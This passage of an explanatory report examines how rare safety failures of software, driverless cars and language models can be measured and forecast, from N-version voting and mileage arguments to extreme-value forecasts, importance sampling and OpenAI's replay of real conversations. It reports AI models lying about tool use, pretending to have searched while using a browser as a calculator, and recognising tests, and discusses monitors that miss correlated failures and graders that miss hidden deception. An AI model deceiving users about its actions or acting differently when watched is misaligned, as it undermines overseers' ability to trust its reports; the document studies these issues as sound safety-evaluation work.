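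*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with coding agents, giving the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems, each writing in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. At least two of them failed on the same test in 429 of the million further tests, compared with an expected 115. Many programs, across different agents and languages, had used the wrong circle in a geometric check.

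The same experiments show that voting still helps.

| Experiment | Average failure rate, one version | Three versions voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.07% | 0.004% | about 17 times |
| NASA | 0.6% | 0.02% | 30 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 0.039% | 0.013% | 3 times |

If Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, voting would have given an improvement of more than 600 times. In the 2026 experiment, most of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged 173 failures. A vote among three programs corrects a mistake that only one of them makes, but if two make the same mistake, the result of the vote is also wrong.

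No feasible experiment can show that software versions fail independently at the low failure rates aviation needs. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A 100-year test would have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure.

### The miles a driverless car would need

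In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The zero-failure formula gives the distance needed to show a rate below that at 95 percent confidence:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

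Ten years later, one operator, Waymo, has driven about that far, mostly while carrying passengers. It reported a total of 271 million driverless miles in September 2026 (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). It adds about 50 million a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026), so the total was probably above 300 million by December.

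The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. The human fatality rate includes deaths in crashes that someone else caused, so the driverless count must include them too. The human rate covers all American roads, while robotaxis serve selected cities. Waymo has also changed its software over time, so its total mileage combines results from different versions.

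Waymo's data are much stronger on injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's claim of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82 percent reduction. That implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. With that many crashes, chance alone would move the reduction only between about 79 and 85 percent. The estimate for human drivers is less certain, but even if it were a fifth too high, the reduction would be 78 percent. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

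A similar reduction in deaths is plausible but harder to show. At the human rate, about three deaths would occur in 271 million miles, and at a rate 82 percent lower, about one would occur in twice that distance. Demonstrating the lower rate directly would take 1.5 billion miles without a death.

A system can also have a good average safety record and still be dangerous in some conditions. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that in November 2026, California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. The cars had presumably driven most of their miles elsewhere, so those miles were weak evidence about safety in construction zones.

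### What regulators accept instead

Regulators approve aircraft, reactors and driverless cars without billions of hours of failure-free testing. For software, they rely heavily on evidence about how developers built it. Under aviation's DO-178 standards, developers write down requirements, trace each one to code and tests, and have other people check the work. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the current version, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting a failure rate from these records because its drafters found no method that deserved confidence.

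Littlewood and Strigini consider the practices reasonable but object that there is little hard evidence of how well they work. Following a standard's recommended practices does not show that the software meets the failure rate the standard attaches to them. It is better evidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If assessors could justify 99.9 percent confidence in that, the chance of such a fault ever causing an accident would be at most 0.1 percent, however many hours the fleet flew, and they would not need to estimate a failure rate.

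Fault analysis works back from a possible accident to the failures that could cause it, or forward from a part's failure to its effects. Designers can then add a safe response. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and if they disagreed, the system disconnected and the crew could land safely without it. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red. Neither safeguard helps if both programs make the same mistake.

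Physical limits reduce the damage from remaining failures, so a weaker reliability requirement is acceptable. A feasible test can then show that the system meets it, as in the FAA's scheme for low-risk drones.

Gradual release limits the damage while evidence accumulates. By the formula above, a car that has driven 10 million miles without a failure has a 91 percent chance of driving another million without one, but only a 9 percent chance of driving another 100 million. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a stricter version called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of no failure in the next period.

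Monitoring lets the operator stop or repair a system after release, as Waymo's freeway pause shows. It can also limit total accidents even when the failure rate is not very low. Suppose a program has ten dangerous faults, engineers remove each one after its first failure, and other safeguards stop 99 in 100 failures from becoming accidents. The expected number of accidents over the program's life is then at most 0.1. This limit holds only if engineers notice every failure and every repair succeeds. Bishop explains in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing alone gives bounds too weak for avionics.

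A safety case sets out the claim, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them, so that an assessor can challenge any step. It doesn't make weak evidence stronger. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that if the evidence cannot support the requirement, society should openly decide whether to accept a weaker requirement, at least at first. This is more honest than keeping a target of at most one failure per billion hours when nobody can check whether a system meets it.

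### Adding prior evidence to clean miles

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a test result with evidence from before the test. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which is hard to justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the assessor instead states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

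For a test with no failures, the pessimistic prior has only two possible failure rates. With probability θ the rate is exactly ε, and otherwise it is just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. Clean trials are more likely at the lower rate, so they shift belief towards it. To reach 95 percent confidence, the odds in favour of the lower rate must be at least 19 to 1, which takes about

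n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's problem, setting p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of that rate. They report results for prior confidence levels of 10 and 90 percent, and the table adds three other levels.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
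| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The main objection is that the method is only as good as the argument for θ. In the last row, an assessor who begins with 95 percent confidence needs no road test. Zhao and colleagues would base that argument on simulation, the record of similar systems, and simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These sources are sensible, but 90 percent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a bold claim to make before it has driven on public roads.

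With 90 percent prior confidence, a single death raises the method's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the most pessimistic prior is one under which a good car almost never kills anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is bad.

A software update also weakens the evidence. Suppose the old version has 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80 percent confident, the new version needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor has no separate evidence that the new version meets the engineering goal.

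At 90 percent confidence, prior evidence cuts the trial count to about a quarter. That could make a driverless-car test feasible, but demonstrating aviation's target would still take about 750 million flight hours without a failure.

### Which of these work for AI models

Limits on harm are the easiest to copy. If an AI agent can spend no more than $100 a day, it can't lose more than that a day through its own payments, whatever its failure rate. The limit has to be enforced outside the model, in software that engineers can check. Such limits don't help with harmful information, because a developer can't control what people do with instructions for a weapon after reading them.

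Developers can also release a model in stages and withdraw it if it fails, unless they have published its weights (the numbers that define it). But a rare failure usually won't appear in a small first stage, so the later stages still depend on monitoring that can recognise one.

Using a second model to check the first is a form of redundancy, and it has the same weakness as voting programs, because the two models' errors may be correlated. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times and its monitor misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If those errors are independent, one dangerous answer gets through in every 10 million answers. If the monitor instead misses a tenth of this particular model's dangerous answers, perhaps because both models learned from similar data, one gets through in every 100,000. A developer therefore has to measure the monitor on the model's own failures,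 which are rare when the model is very safe.

Fault analysis is much weaker for trained models, because there is no accepted account of why they fail. In Ron and colleagues' programs, an engineer can find and correct the lines that use the wrong circle, and work out which inputs they affect. A language model has no such lines to correct when it gives a dangerous answer. Retraining may stop it from giving that answer to one prompt without removing the cause, so the earlier calculation with ten removable faults doesn't apply. Developers also can't list all the ways the model might fail.

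Road vehicle standards partly avoid this problem by working with conditions instead of causes. Patel and Jung explain that ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in cars, requires developers to identify cases in which a system meets its safety requirements for only some inputs, and to report them to the engineers responsible for the larger system. This is useful for conditions that sensors can measure, such as rain and distance, but much less useful for written requests.

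Good development practice also can't establish that a machine-learning system is free of faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accepts that a reactor's protection software may be fault-free but says that nobody can expect this of driverless-car software, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Nobody can expect it of a chatbot either, and while records of its training data and safety work may show that the developer was careful, they don't show that dangerous answers are impossible, or how rare they are.

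Conservative Bayesian inference would work for a chatbot if someone could justify the prior. Suppose a developer is 90 percent confident that its model fails at most once in 10 million conversations, and wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. It would need about 75,000 trials without a failure, instead of the 300,000 it would need without the prior. The obvious source for the 90 percent is the record of earlier models. But even if 18 of 20 earlier models had failed at most once in 10 million conversations, the true share could be as low as 68 percent, and with 68 percent prior confidence the new model would need about 220,000 trials. Establishing that rate for the 18 models would also take about 30 million conversations without a failure for each one.

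## Forecasting rare model failures from small samples

The rule of three treats all clean answers alike, but some came much closer to failure than others. A model that refused a request may have had a 1 in 100 chance of complying, or a 1 in a billion chance. Some forecasting methods measure this chance for each prompt and use it to estimate how often failures too rare to appear in a test will occur. Another approach uses an unreleased model to replay real conversations and counts its failures.

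### What a probability adds to a pass or a fail

Suppose testers run two models once on each of 1,000 prompts and neither fails, so both get the same upper bound of 0.3 percent on their failure rate. The testers then measure each prompt's chance of producing a bad output. For both models, one prompt in 100 has a chance of at least 1 in a million. But one prompt in 1,000 has a chance of at least 1 in 10,000 with model A, and only 1 in 500,000 with model B. If these trends continue, the worst prompt in a larger set will be much more likely to produce a bad output from model A than from model B.

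| Number of prompts | Chance of a bad output from the worst prompt, model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 260,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 77,000 |

Each model would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of completing the 1,000-prompt test without a failure, so pass/fail results alone could not distinguish them.

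The table uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025), a paper on software testing, explains that the theory needs a graded measure because pass-or-fail results have no extremes to study. Car-safety researchers use near misses as this measure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes work that estimated the probability of a collision from how close cars came to colliding in ordinary driving.

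### Extending a line through the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the theory to language models. They first measure p, the chance that a given prompt leads to the bad output. In most of their experiments, the bad output is one fixed sentence containing dangerous information. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so multiplying these gives the exact probability of the sentence, however small, without any sampling. They then convert p to a score:

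score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Next, they take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all prompts would exceed each one. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score corresponds to a share of about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest to about 1 in 100. They fit a straight line to these ten points:

ln(share of prompts above the score) = a × score + b

The slope, a, is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Among n prompts in use, the worst should be near the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast:

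score of the worst prompt = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting the score back to a probability gives the chance of a bad output from that prompt. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For model A in the table, that factor is two thirds.

The straight line is an assumption. For many distributions, the distribution of the largest value in a big sample approaches one of three standard forms, and a straight tail corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues support this choice with an analogy to how models improve with more training, and with the line's fit to their data.

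The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of prompts whose chance of a bad output exceeds some limit, such as 50 percent. The other is the chance of at least one bad output when users send n prompts once each:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts that sought harmful information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts on sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, or up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one bad output. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and the baseline they compared it with fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows their average errors converted to factors.

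| Forecast | Typical error, line through the ten highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad output from the worst prompt | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of prompts above a limit | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 19 times | 330 times |

The line did much better than the bell curve, but an error of a factor of 47 is still large. If the forecast for the worst prompt were 1 in 10,000 and too low by that factor, the true chance would be about 1 in 200. The line's forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

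The probability of one fixed sentence also leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term. The typical error for the worst prompt fell to a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst. This task was easier because the forecasts extended to at most 10,000 prompts and failures had to be common enough to show up in a few hundred answers.

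The forecasts performed less well when used to make a decision. Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models would find the more dangerous prompt on a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that won more often.

### When the worst prompts are of a new kind

In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, all the prompts on one topic came from the same model with the same instructions, so a small sample probably represented the rest well. Real users' prompts are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested, which had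 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was about 60 times too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several causes. Random variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. A bend in the tail can make it too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the test is missing a kind of prompt. If one real prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss the trick about 90 percent of the time, but a million user prompts will include it about 100 times. The line then describes only the other prompts, and drawing it differently can't supply the missing information.

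One remedy is to train the model so that its rare failures are easier to forecast. The method repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test and a simulated deployment, and trains the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version on the toxic prompts cut it by a factor of 3.2 with very little change to the model. The training needs safeguards because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. Without them, the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Training also requires examples of the rare prompts, so it offers little protection against a trick nobody has thought of.

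### Making rare outputs common enough to count

Jones and colleagues' method requires a probability for each prompt, and estimating a small probability by ordinary sampling takes many samples. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, 500 samples will contain no harmful answers 95 percent of the time. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution.

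Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe copy of it. They make the copy less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They weight each harmful answer from the copy by the original model's probability of giving that answer divided by the copy's probability. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers sampled from the copy.

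Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the copy gives it once in five. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 100 will be harmful, and 100 × 0.0005 / 500 recovers the original rate of 0.0001. Real answers vary and so do their weights, which makes the estimate noisier. The estimate will usually be too low if the copy rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original produces.

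In tests on small open models, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also show how much a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. For each request, they took the model's most likely answer and then sampled 10,000 answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
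|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Small changes in wording also affected the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. Checking the lower figure would take far more than 10,000 ordinary samples, but the size of the jump shows why a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk for others.

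Angell and colleagues then applied extreme value theory to 30 percent of the reworded requests to forecast the worst of the rest, with good results. This is a mild test because the remaining 70 percent is only about twice as large as the sample, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

A related problem is estimating how often a random input leads to a rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied single tokens that models with one to four layers would output between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, and they used 4.3 billion random inputs to determine the true probabilities. Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the output, so Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's activations. One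 such method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, turning 65,000 observations into over 4 billion artificial ones. It works well only if the two parts are independent.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their alternative estimates the probability in stages. If one activation in ten passes the first stage, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for eight stages, the probability is 0.1^8, or 1 in 100 million, although no single stage is rare. This method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models and about equal on the other. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, however, recombination could score better because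 it tends to overestimate, which is usually the preferable error in a safety test.

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers seldom have. Testers who can only collect answers can still forecast what happens when an attacker retries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the chance of success as varying from prompt to prompt, following a beta distribution. If every prompt has a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, 63 percent of prompts will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If the average is still 1 percent but most of the risk is in a few prompts (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9), only 22 percent will. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to divide a small number of attempts between problems to make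 such forecasts, and checks the forecasts against 10,000 attempts per problem.

### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI avoids much of the mismatch between test prompts and real use by building its tests from real user conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Graders then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same graders measure the rate in real use.

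For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. The table shows rates for nine of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed | Earlier model, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
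| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

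The simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Correcting an error in the recorded GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts made this comparison less favourable to the simulation. The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. In the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half, its forecast was more accurate than GPT-5.2's rate eight times. Across several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes 84 percent of the time. In the 13 cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts, the simulation was right 12 times and the usual tests seven times.

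Replayed conversations also give the model fewer clues that it is in a test. A separate model identified at least 98.9 percent of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. In a trial with about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, another model imitated the tools' responses. When it had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, a model asked to pick out the real session was right only about half the time.

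Outside evaluators can't use private traffic, so OpenAI also tested the method on public conversations. Forecasts from replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations per model were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate given that the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024. However, they came from users of OpenAI's own models, so they may work less well for other companies' models.

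Replaying traffic can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, but could reliably find only those that occurred in more than about 0.003 percent of conversations. That limit is about seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because they assumed that an audit needs ten examples to detect a new behaviour and allowed for ten possible new kinds. At a million conversations a day, a behaviour just below their limit would occur nearly 30 times a day.

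### Whether a forecast can justify a pass

Forecasts also assume that the model and the conditions of its use stay the same. Retraining can change the shape of the tail, so a forecast for the old model does not carry over to the new one. Rates can drift even without retraining. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system's hidden instructions may explain part of this.

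The grader must also judge the rarest outputs correctly. As with AILuminate, even a small false-positive rate can be much larger than a tiny failure rate, and importance sampling does not correct for this. If a grader wrongly flags one ordinary refusal with a weight of 1 among 500 samples, the estimate rises by 0.002, which is 20 times a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Graders that rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception will also miss cases if the reasoning stops revealing the model's intentions.

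No standard or company framework appears to accept a forecast of this kind as grounds for a pass. OpenAI calls its simulation "a complementary signal" in its pre-release review, alongside targeted tests and red-teaming, and considers conventional tests better for rare but severe harms. The company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, and it reported about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. It presented this as evidence of improvement, with a caution about evaluation awareness, but gave no maximum rate for Astra to pass.

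A regulator could turn a forecast into a pass rule by adding a margin based on past errors. For GPT-5.4, all the errors larger than a factor of two were underestimates, so the margin should raise the forecast. Multiplying every forecast by four would have covered 19 of the 20 observed rates, but covering all 20 would have required a factor of 21. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the forecast is 1 in 500,000, the model passes with a factor of four and fails with a factor of 21. These errors come from fairly common misbehaviour, so they can't justify a margin for failures that occur once in 10 million conversations. For those, a forecast could at most supply some of the prior evidence in a conservative Bayesian calculation. Someone would still have to defend the assumption that the tail continues as expected.
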